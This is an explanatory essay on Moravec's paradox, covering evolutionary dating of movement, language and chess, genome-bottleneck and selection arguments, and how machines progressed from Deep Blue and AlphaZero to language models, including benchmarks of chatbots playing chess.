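Multicellular animals arose more than 600 million years ago. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026), the first nervous systems probably appeared before the Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. The best candidate for an early muscle fossil is a rock impression from Newfoundland, about 560 million years old. It shows twisted bundles of fibres, as Liu, Matthews and colleagues reported in *Haootia quadriformis n. gen., n. sp., interpreted as a muscular cnidarian impression* (2014).

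These dates may be too recent. Lampreys are eel-like fish without jaws. Their ancestors separated from those of mammals about 560 million years ago, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022). Lampreys and mammals both have networks of neurons in the spinal cord that produce the rhythm of swimming or walking. If their common ancestor had these networks, nervous systems must be older than the split.

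Walking on four legs came later. Many four-legged animals move each front leg together with the diagonally opposite hind leg, and fossil trackways record this gait from about 395 million years ago. *From Fin to Limb* (Miyake, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same diagonal pattern in the swimming of the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish related to the first land animals, so the pattern may be older than legs.

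The oldest evidence of walking on two legs comes from *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, which lived about seven million years ago. In *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, Williams, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a thigh bone and two forearm bones. The bones are shaped most like a chimpanzee's, but the thigh bone has a small bump, where a hip ligament attached, that researchers have otherwise found only in species that walked upright. Another team had rejected earlier claims that these bones came from an upright walker.

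When skilled hands evolved depends on what counts as skill. *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity* (2021) combined models of a thumb muscle with the shapes of fossil bones, and concluded that an efficient grip between thumb and fingers appeared about two million years ago. Stone tools from Gona in Ethiopia are older, at 2.6 million years, and there are disputed signs of tool use from 3.3 million years ago, according to *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use* (2026). Some dexterity is probably even older. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (2025) found that, across all primates, species with longer thumbs tend to have larger brains, and most of these species never made stone tools.

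Language is the hardest to date. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, reasoned that since every human population has language, the capacity for it must have existed before the first population separated from the rest. They collected 15 genetic studies of when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa split off. The upper estimates ranged from 110,000 to 210,000 years ago, but the medians pointed to about 135,000. On this reasoning, the capacity must have existed by then, but it could be much older. The reasoning assumes that interbreeding after the split didn't spread the capacity between populations.

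Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argued for a much earlier date. They thought Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would make language at least as old as our common ancestor with them, who lived about half a million years ago. *Dating the Origin of Language Using Phonemic Diversity* (2012) estimated the age of language from the number of distinct sounds in languages. The result fitted archaeological signs that behaviour grew more complex between 350,000 and 150,000 years ago.

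Chess is much more recent than movement or language. It descends from an Indian game of about the sixth century, and European players settled most of the modern rules about 500 years ago.

| Skill | Approximate age in years | Times as old as the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with nerves and muscles | 560 million | 1.4 |
| Walking on four legs | 395 million | 56 |
| Walking upright | 7 million | 3.5 |
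| Gripping efficiently with the thumb | 2 million | 4 to 15 |
| Language | 135,000 to 500,000 | 90 to 330 |
| Chess | 1,500 | |

The dispute over when language began doesn't affect the order, because even the early date makes language younger than the human grip. But language is much closer in age to the grip than to chess.

### From age to difficulty

Moravec based his explanation on these differences in age. In a passage of *Mind Children* quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". That figure is too high, since animals have existed for less than a billion years. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old and that people hadn't yet mastered it.

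Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, described how newer skills use older ones. People invented written procedures such as bookkeeping within the last ten thousand years. A clerk recognises symbols as his ancestors recognised berries, and handles a pencil as they handled a hunting stick. But he also has to ignore the feel of the chair and the noise down the hall, although alertness to such things kept his ancestors alive. Moravec thought that suppressing it makes clerical work hard, much more than the little thinking the work requires. A machine has nothing to suppress, and a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add better and faster than a person.

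Skills that evolved long ago are harder for engineers to reproduce partly because the machine has to match people, and long selection has made people very good at seeing and moving, but not at chess. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it because it was never essential to their survival. Writing a program that plays much better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult.

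Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important, but that a skill's age isn't enough to make it hard for machines. He adds that being better at the skill must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Moravec at least hinted at this in his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, where he wrote that our ancestors prevailed because they were ahead in the competition to find food, escape danger and protect their young. Erdil made it a separate condition, so in his account a skill can be ancient and still easy for machines.

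Age matters because natural selection is slow. Erdil notes that even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common among bacteria in a laboratory. Suppose a gene variant gives people a weaker advantage, so that carriers have 1% more children than everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation, so the variant takes about 1,400 generations to spread from one person in 10,000 to 99 in 100. At 25 years per generation, that is 35,000 years.

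Language has existed for at least 5,400 generations, long enough for many such variants to spread, especially since they can spread at the same time. Chess has existed for about 60 generations, so even if the variant helped people play chess and good players had 1% more children, it would have reached fewer than two people in 10,000.

Erdil includes the second condition because a skill's age alone does not make it hard for machines. Animal communication is very old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. Erdil's explanation is that an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so there was little pressure to improve until human culture began to change rapidly.

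The example is weaker than it looks, because sending data quickly is a very different task from holding a conversation. Erdil's explanation also doesn't cover signals that other animals already respond to. For example, a male bird with a better song may father more chicks even if every other male sings badly. But the explanation suggests why language belongs between chess and movement. Once most people in a group could talk, a poor talker was presumably at a real disadvantage, so selection for language may have been strong, though only for a few hundred thousand years.

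Reasoning does not meet the condition of age. Erdil argues that the general reasoning skills that set us apart from chimpanzees are too new for natural selection to have improved them much. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six to eight million years ago, according to Williams and colleagues, so anything that only humans can do must have evolved since then. The first muscles are much older than that, but walking on two legs is about as recent, which poses a problem for the argument, as discussed later.

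### A genome too small for the wiring

Natural selection can improve a skill only by changing genes, so the argument also depends on what genes can specify. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 MB

Erdil's figure of 400 MB is too low, but the difference hardly matters compared with the data needed to describe the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Storing the strength of each synapse in one byte would take 100 TB, about 130,000 times the capacity of the genome.

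In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) did a similar calculation for which neurons connect to which. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so 10^14 synapses take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 TB, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A very small animal's genome has plenty of room for its wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the same method gives only about 7 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

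Erdil concludes that human genes can specify only general features, such as the brain's architecture, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, and that people must learn the rest. Erdil uses this genome bottleneck argument to compare evolution to the engineers' work of designing an artificial neural network and choosing how to train it. In this comparison, a human lifetime corresponds to the training itself, which adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until it performs well.

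He then estimates how much computation a lifetime of learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times per second on average, and he counts each firing as one arithmetic operation:

10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second

10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

A billion seconds is a little over 30 years. Moravec estimated the lower of the two rates, 100 trillion calculations per second, by scaling up from the retina. He warned that a machine that had to simulate every neuron would need a higher rate, perhaps much higher.

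Erdil estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain, and much more data. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman at everything. Since they weren't, he infers that the brain has much better algorithms for some tasks. This advantage doesn't extend to every task, since many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about the text reasonably well.

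Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to be for skills that are old and valuable. Nobody inherits a method specifically for learning chess, so a chess player relies on abilities that evolved for other purposes. An engineer can outperform those abilities at chess with a cruder method and a lot of computation.

### How much is there at birth?

Zador accepts the bottleneck but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about learning. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches, so neither has time to learn much. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

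Zador argues that 750 MB can account for so much behaviour because genes contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" takes one line and can wire a grid of any size. The same point weakens Erdil's inference. The 100 TB is the space needed to list the strength of every synapse separately, and the strengths may follow patterns that take far less space to describe. The genome is too small to hold a complete list, but this can't show how much of a skill people learn.

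Zador also explains why selection would favour innate skills. Imagine two species that perform equally well as adults. One is born with 98% of its adult ability, while the other is born with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to better performance in the end, or when the world changes faster than genes can. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it must learn where the local ones are.

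Humans are an exception, since they may spend more time learning than any other animal. A toddler needs months of practice to walk, whereas a colt needs only a few hours. Erdil's account may therefore fit people better than it fits most animals. But the spinal networks that set the rhythm of walking are much the same across vertebrates, so even a toddler is learning to control a system that is partly there at birth.

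*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), a follow-up to Zador's paper, combines innate ability and learning in a model with two loops. The inner loop is learning within a lifetime, and the outer loop is evolution, which changes the genes that set up each new brain. Because the genes can't contain all the wiring, only a compressed version passes from one generation to the next, which favours simple circuits that are useful in many situations.

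On this model, a lifetime estimate of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP leaves out the computation done by the outer loop, which Zador describes as drawing on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The result takes up less space than a film, but nobody knows how much computation it would take to find it again. Engineers can search far more cleverly than natural selection, so they might need much less than evolution used. The ranking stays much the same whether the brain's advantage in movement lies in its wiring at birth or in how it learns, because in both cases engineers would have more to discover for movement than for chess.

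### Does strong selection make people alike?

Erdil's use of the gap between the median person and the best also depends on the claim that people differ little in skills that have been under strong natural selection.

The classic argument for it is a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In biology, fitness means success in leaving offspring. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in a trait that comes from the separate effects of genes added together, and it largely determines how far offspring resemble their parents. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, states the theorem as follows:

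rise in average fitness due to natural selection = additive genetic variance in fitness

Selection therefore needs genetic differences, and it tends to use them up. If sure-footed goats have more young, the variants that make them sure-footed will spread until every goat has them. Grafen adds that the theorem covers only directional selection, which pushes a trait one way. Under stabilising selection, animals in the middle of the range do best. If goats with very long or very short legs fall more often, selection will remove both extremes and the herd will become more alike.

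Some evidence fits this. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that is due to additive genetic variance. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that studies of many wild populations have found almost no heritability in traits important to fitness. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) notes that breeding experiments usually lower such traits faster than they raise them. We would expect this if past selection had already pushed the traits close to their limit.

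But heritability can also be low because individuals differ greatly for reasons other than inheritance, such as food and luck. In 1992, the geneticist David Houle instead compared each trait's genetic variance with its average value, and found that traits close to fitness were more variable than body measurements. *Heritability is not Evolvability* (Hansen, Pélabon and Houle, 2011) repeated the comparison with 1,465 estimates from 157 studies of animals and plants. The last column below converts the paper's medians into a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

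| Kind of trait | Heritability | Genetic variance divided by the square of the average | Genetic standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life history, such as fertility and survival | 0.16 | 0.95% | 10% |
| Behaviour | 0.26 | 1.93% | 14% |
| Size, measured as length | 0.35 | 0.09% | 3% |
| Size, measured as weight or volume | 0.27 | 0.94% | 10% |

Selection acts more directly on fertility and survival than on leg length, yet genetic variation in fertility and survival is about three times as large, relative to each trait's average. With non-genetic causes included, the spread is roughly 24% of the average for life-history traits such as these and 5% for lengths.

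The comparison depends on the units, as it did with Wechsler's ratios. An animal that is 3% longer in every direction is about 9% heavier, so size measured by weight varies about as much as life-history traits do. Erdil's rule would suggest that the traits closest to fitness vary least, but no choice of units makes this true.

Hansen and colleagues suggest that complex traits vary more because they have more parts that a mutation or a bad environment can disturb. Fertility, for example, depends on nearly everything in the body working properly. Skilled movement does too, so we might expect people to differ widely in it as well. Hill's list of basic questions in his field still included why there is so much genetic variation.

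Direct measurements of fitness in wild animals have given different estimates of its additive genetic variance. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns and found variance close to zero, though with a lot of uncertainty. An earlier study found substantial variance across 19 populations of wild birds and mammals, according to *Low interspecific variation and no phylogenetic signal in additive genetic variance* (2023).

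Liu and colleagues found a clear exception in yeast. They crossed two strains that had adapted to different conditions and measured more than 400 traits in about 1,000 of the offspring. The traits that mattered most to evolution had the highest heritability. Presumably, different genetic variants had become fixed in each strain, and crossing the strains restored variation among the offspring.

Strong selection thus doesn't reliably make individuals alike. Fisher's theorem is also about overall fitness, not any one skill. Two people may be equally likely to raise children even if one runs far better, because the other may resist disease better. These points weaken Erdil's proposal to treat the spread between people as a sign of past selection. They weaken his ranking of the three skills much less, because he can argue for it from the skills' age and value alone.

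### Old circuits in new skills

The table dates each skill as if it were a separate invention. By that count, upright walking is about seven million years old, but it inherited much from walking on four legs and, before that, from swimming. Counting those, it has had hundreds of millions of years of optimisation. By the same reasoning, language and chess are old too, because they also rely on ancient brain circuits.

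For example, a lamprey pumps water over its gills and a mammal draws air into its lungs, but Suryanarayana and colleagues report that very similar groups of neurons produce the breathing rhythm in both. People need to control their breath to speak, so speech depends partly on a circuit more than half a billion years old. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* (2015) also links language to the hands, speculating that making stone tools required changes in how the brain controls them, and that mental abilities and early forms of communication developed alongside better tools. More broadly, Zador points out that there is no evidence of any basic principle in the human brain that isn't already present in a mouse's.

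If we date every skill by its oldest part, they are all about the same age and the ranking disappears. If we date them by their newest part, the order survives, but upright walking is no older than the reasoning that Erdil calls too new for much optimisation. He needs an estimate of how much of each skill relies on old circuits, but nobody has one. The share is probably most of walking and much less of grammar. It is smaller still for a chatbot that exchanges text, which doesn't need hearing or speech.

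Reasoning may also depend so closely on perception that a machine can't reason without it. Moravec thought that people use their ability to see points, lines and symmetries to find geometric proofs. He noted that even in long division, they guess the next digit from a sense of proportion that their ancestors may have used to share out food. Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that can be learned without this foundation.

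Chess is a counterexample, because a computer can play it well without sight or touch. Moravec himself described how Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated the best human player in 1997 with an enormous search, stored openings and endgames, and a carefully tuned way of scoring positions. Narayanan would reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that reasoning about open-ended problems also takes common sense.

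If reasoning needs such a foundation, machines should have acquired perception and movement first. Moravec expected them to. He predicted that the first generation of robots would have minds like those of lizards, the second like those of mammals, and the third like those of small primates, and that only the fourth would reason like people. He doubted that programs built only for reasoning would ever have comprehensive common sense about things described in words. As late as 2019, Zador proposed aiming for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away.

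Fluent chatbots arrived before capable robots, which fits Erdil's account better than Moravec's. A defender of Moravec could answer that chatbots still depend on a foundation of perception and movement, because they learned from text by people who can see and move. But then the supply of text would explain their early success at least as well as evolution does.

Erdil's argument also assumes that natural selection keeps improving a skill for as long as it acts on that skill. He admits that extra time would be useless if selection had found the best design early. He doubts that it did, because AI systems still do badly at some tasks, though he concedes that this isn't decisive. This reasoning is also close to circular, because the long optimisation of movement was supposed to explain why machines are bad at it, so that weakness can't also be the main evidence for the long optimisation.

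Lampreys provide independent but mixed evidence. Suryanarayana and colleagues found that the basic plan for controlling movement is virtually identical in lampreys and mammals. Both have a map in the midbrain that turns the eyes and body towards a point in space, and both have a group of dopamine-producing neurons that help start movements, with nearly the same incoming and outgoing connections. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor already had this plan 560 million years ago and selection has mostly preserved it since.

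But a lamprey can do little more than swim, hunt and feed, while humans, who share its basic plan, can play the piano. Almost every part of the system has gained neurons. The cerebellum, which is rudimentary in lampreys, is already well developed in sharks, and primates have added fine control of movement in the cortex. Improvement evidently continued, though more through these additions than through changes to the basic plan.

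If so, the age of a skill is a poor guide to how much selection went into it. Miyake and colleagues argue that the spinal cord can produce the basic coordination of a four-legged gait, with the brain only adjusting it. A design that evolved early and then changed little may be fairly simple to copy, while the newer control of the hands may be harder. That would fit the fact that robots could run before they could use their hands, the opposite of what we would expect from age alone.

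## How machines mastered chess and then language

If Erdil's ranking is right, machines should have matched people at chess before they matched them at conversation, and they did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a computer program passed for human in conversation in an experiment published in 2025. Such dates also depend on what researchers chose to work on, so the computation, data and engineering work that each success required are a better guide to its difficulty.

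### Searching for a move

As Shannon noted, the moves and goal of chess are sharply defined. Both players can also see the whole board. A program can work out exactly which position follows from any move, and nobody needs to judge who played better. Conversation has no rules that list the legal replies, and it doesn't end with a score.

The simplest way to choose a move is to try each one, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. These possibilities form a tree that grows very quickly. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, according to *LLMs suck at deep thinking part 3*, a post on testing AI systems on board games. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* assumes 30 and applies it to a 1956 game between Donald Byrne and Bobby Fischer, in which each player made 41 moves. At 30 moves per position, the number of possible games of that length has 122 digits.

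No computer can search that far, so chess programs stop after a few moves and score the positions they reach. A simple score adds up the pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns, and a better one also includes factors such as king safety. The programs then work backwards through the tree, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose a program playing White has found one move that keeps the game level. It then considers a second move and finds that Black could reply by taking White's queen for nothing. It doesn't need to look at Black's other 34 replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Pruning never changes the program's choice, and it saves most when the program looks at the best moves first. With 35 legal moves in every position, the numbers of final positions to score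 are:

| Moves ahead, counting both players' moves | Without pruning | With pruning, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 billion |

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions per second. At that speed, looking twelve moves ahead would take over 500 years without pruning and about 18 seconds with perfect pruning. Real pruning is imperfect, and its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, wrote in *Deep Blue* (2002) that a three-minute search looked about twelve moves ahead, and further where there were checks and captures.

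In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore had grown by a factor of ten million, which is about 23 doublings. Grace gives a gain of 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware. If that held throughout, faster computers account for 700 to 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 points that separate a beginner from a world champion. The rest of the progress presumably came from better programs, including better scoring and stored openings.

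Chess also got more than its share of computing power. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart of computing power on Carnegie Mellon's robotics website, notes that because chess was prestigious, large companies lent researchers their most powerful machines and researchers built special chess hardware. Part of chess's lead over language is therefore due to its reputation for being hard.

### Learning by self-play

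Deep Blue's designers wrote and tuned its method of scoring positions with help from grandmasters. AlphaZero, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to score positions by playing against itself (Silver and colleagues, *Science*, 2018). It started with the rules of chess and a neural network whose connections had random strengths, so its first games were nonsense.

For each position, the network estimated how promising each legal move was and how the game would probably end. A search then used these estimates to decide which moves to explore further, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusted the network's estimates to match the search's choices and the final result more closely. The improved network guided the search in the next games.

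*LLMs and path autonomy* recounts that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8, then a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The four hours understate how much practice it had, because some 5,000 specialised processors were generating games, 44 million of them over the whole nine-hour run. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero had the experience of roughly 240 such lifetimes. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

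Self-play works for chess because the rules are enough to generate practice games and determine who won each one. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, matched AlphaZero without access to the rules during its search. Instead, it learned to predict what its moves would lead to, though it still had to be given the result of each game. Two chatbots could hold 44 million conversations with each other, but no rule would determine which ones had gone well.

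### How much computing power chess needs

Moravec had tried to work out in advance how powerful a computer would have to be to match people. In a paper written the year Deep Blue won, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so:

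100 instructions × 1 million points × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec rated Deep Blue's special chips at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or about 3% of that. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 3% of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate for the brain.

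This is weak support, because nobody had measured what share of his brainpower Kasparov could use for chess. If Deep Blue had needed 10 million MIPS, a share of 10% would have seemed just as plausible. The figure also reflects how much computing power Deep Blue had, which turned out to be far more than grandmaster chess needs. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while running on a mobile phone. It examined about 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's top speed, and the phone's processor ran at about 500 MIPS, half of what Moravec estimated was needed to match one retina.

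Moravec's forecast about hardware has been more accurate. He expected computers with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's leading graphics card for gamers, which went on sale for $1,600 in 2022, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to the 100 trillion instructions per second that he thought would match a brain. Erdil likewise compares the brain's computing power to that of a single H100, a chip that AI companies use by the thousand. If computing power were enough, a cheap machine could already do everything a person can.

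### From grammar rules to predicting words

Early language programs relied on rules that people wrote by hand, much as Deep Blue did. This worked when the program's world was small enough. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in typed English, carry out orders and answer questions about what it had done. It had a record of every object on the table and a modest vocabulary.

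Outside such worlds, the rules ran into ambiguity that grammar can't resolve. Winograd gave the example of councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" refers to the councillors, but if we replace "feared" with "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a program needs information about what councillors and demonstrators are likely to want. Programmers would have had to write down a rule for this and for millions of other everyday facts, most of which people have never put into words.

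Programs that learned from examples first did better at the peripheral parts of language, such as recognising letters and sounds. According to Moravec, the good text-reading programs of the late 1980s used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned entirely from samples. In 1992, a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

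Modern chatbots depend on a simple exercise, which is to predict the next word of a text. A language model is a neural network that gives every possible next word a probability. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next, and measures the error as

error = −log2(probability given to the actual next word)

The error is 1 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave that word a probability of one in 1,024. Training then slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to mark the model's answers, because the text contains the right words.

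Predicting the next word is harder than it sounds. If a story says that Anna left ice cream in a hot car for four hours and came back to find that it had ..., a model needs something that works like knowledge of ice cream and heat to rank "melted" among the likeliest next words. Similarly, to continue either version of the permit example sensibly, a model must in effect determine whom "they" refers to.

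For decades, researchers had tried to predict words by counting which words follow which. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 sequences of five words, and almost none of them appear in any text. Neural networks address this problem by turning each word into a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so what a network learns about "dog" partly applies to "cat". In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that weighs how much each earlier word matters for predicting the next one and that trains efficiently on large amounts of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a transformer further trained on conversations that people had written or ranked.

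### A child's words and a model's words

A child learns to talk from far less language than a large language model is trained on. *Call for Papers – The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) announced a contest to train language models on as much language as a child gets. It estimated that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 12 trillion words.

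The model was therefore trained on between 140,000 and 500,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. Even a child who hears 7 million words a year would need 1.7 million years to hear as many.

Erdil infers from gaps like this that the brain must have better algorithms. For language, the inference is reasonable, but the ratio exaggerates the advantage. The model also learned dozens of languages, several programming languages and much law and medicine, which no twelve-year-old knows. A child also learns from more than words. When someone says "cup", the child can usually see the cup, reach for it and get a response.

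The contest showed that the amount of text a model needs depends heavily on what we test. The 2023 winner learned from no more than 100 million words, yet it was slightly better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones than an earlier Llama model, which had learned from two trillion tokens. So a machine can learn a lot of grammar from the number of words a child encounters. Models probably use most of the extra text to learn about the world, and some to make up for the sights and experiences they lack.

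AlphaZero trained on 240 lifetimes of games, which exceeds a person's experience by much less than Llama's training did. AlphaZero also became far better than any person, while the goal for Llama was only to match people. Deep Blue and Pocket Fritz needed no such training. If the brain's advantage is measured by how little experience it needs, the advantage is larger for language than for chess, as Erdil would expect.

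### Passing for human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled version of the conversation test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were students at a Californian university and paid online workers. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its conversations, much more often than they picked the real person. They picked Llama 3.1 405B in 56%, about as often as if they had been guessing.

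Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fooled the judges only 36% of the time, although its command of English was the same. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with a few hand-written rules, fooled them 23% of the time, while the fluent GPT-4o managed 21%. The test evidently measures how human a machine seems, and a machine can fail by being too polished. 2025 is therefore a late date for human-level conversation, since machines might have passed a test of whether replies made sense in 2023.

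The dates for chess and conversation are also based on different standards. Deep Blue beat the best player in the world, whereas Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4.5 with ordinary people chatting. A fairer date for chess would be 1967, when Mac Hack, a program from MIT, began winning tournament games against amateurs. By that standard, machines reached an ordinary human level in chess more than 50 years before they did in conversation, rather than 28.

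The computing power for conversation has two parts, running the model and training it. A model does about two arithmetic operations per connection for every token, so Llama 3.1 405B, with its 405 billion connections, needs about 2.7 trillion operations per second to write as fast as a person speaks. That is close to Moravec's figure for Deep Blue and several thousand times what the phone had. Training takes about six operations per connection for every token:

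6 × 405 billion connections × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Llama at Deep Blue's speed would have taken 400,000 years, so even someone who knew exactly how to build it in 1997 couldn't have trained it. The training also used about four times as much computation as the top of Erdil's range for a human lifetime.

Measured by computation and data, language was much harder for machines than chess. Engineering work is more difficult to compare. Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing chess chips in 1985 and worked for twelve years before the victory over Kasparov. Far more people worked on language, over seven decades, but they shared tools and chips with the rest of AI, and much of what they built now serves other purposes too.

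### Language models at the chessboard

The first fluent chatbots played chess badly. Soon after ChatGPT's release, people set it against Stockfish for fun, and it made many elementary blunders and illegal moves, according to The Spectator. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested several models on the same 1,000 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 19.5% and proposed an illegal move in 18.3%. Claude 3 Opus, another leading model at the time, solved 7.2% and proposed an illegal move in almost half. GPT-4o did best, solving 50.1% and proposing an illegal move in 12.7%.

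Language models didn't reliably get better at chess as they got better at conversation. In 2023, Mathieu Acher estimated that a version of GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model than GPT-4, played at about 1,750 Elo, the level of a decent club player. It played by continuing the written record of a game, which is very close to how language models are trained. Two years later, most chatbots were still weaker than casual players. The average Chess.com user is rated 611, and among the models rated in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 exceeded that. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat a program that imitates a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

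In 2026, the best models became respectable players. By May, GPT-5.5 led a public ranking with 1,532 points (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which covers models released up to November, rates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1,996 after 61 games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867. Claude's rating is based on only 11 games and could be off by more than 200 points. Ten entries rank above GPT-6 Astra. The scale approximates that of Lichess, a chess website whose ratings tend to be higher than chess federations' ratings, so we can't compare these numbers directly with the 1,532 or the 611. They are still club players' ratings, far below a grandmaster's.

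The models' errors suggest what is difficult for them. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from early 2026 play 40 games against each of the others. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost if they failed four times to produce a valid move. Gemini 3 Pro needed a retry less than once in five games, whereas the weakest models often needed more than ten in a single game. Only 10 to 20% of those retries came in the first half of the game, probably because the models had memorised standard openings. Later, a common mistake was to leave the king in check.

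Language models can fail many chess puzzles even when they are given a list of legal moves. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly cheaper models on 559 puzzles, each with such a list. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55%. It wrote about 940 tokens before each move, while a smaller version that wrote only 14 solved 26%. Working through the options seems to help, as it does for a person, but writing more doesn't guarantee a better result. Another model, Muse Spark, wrote more than 8,000 tokens per move and solved 32%.

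Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says the language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of brute-force calculation, and likens this to human play. This description explains their openings better than their errors. Most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways, and a slightly odd word does little harm. In chess, a move that looks typical may be illegal or lose the queen, and the model has to keep track of every piece to avoid such moves.

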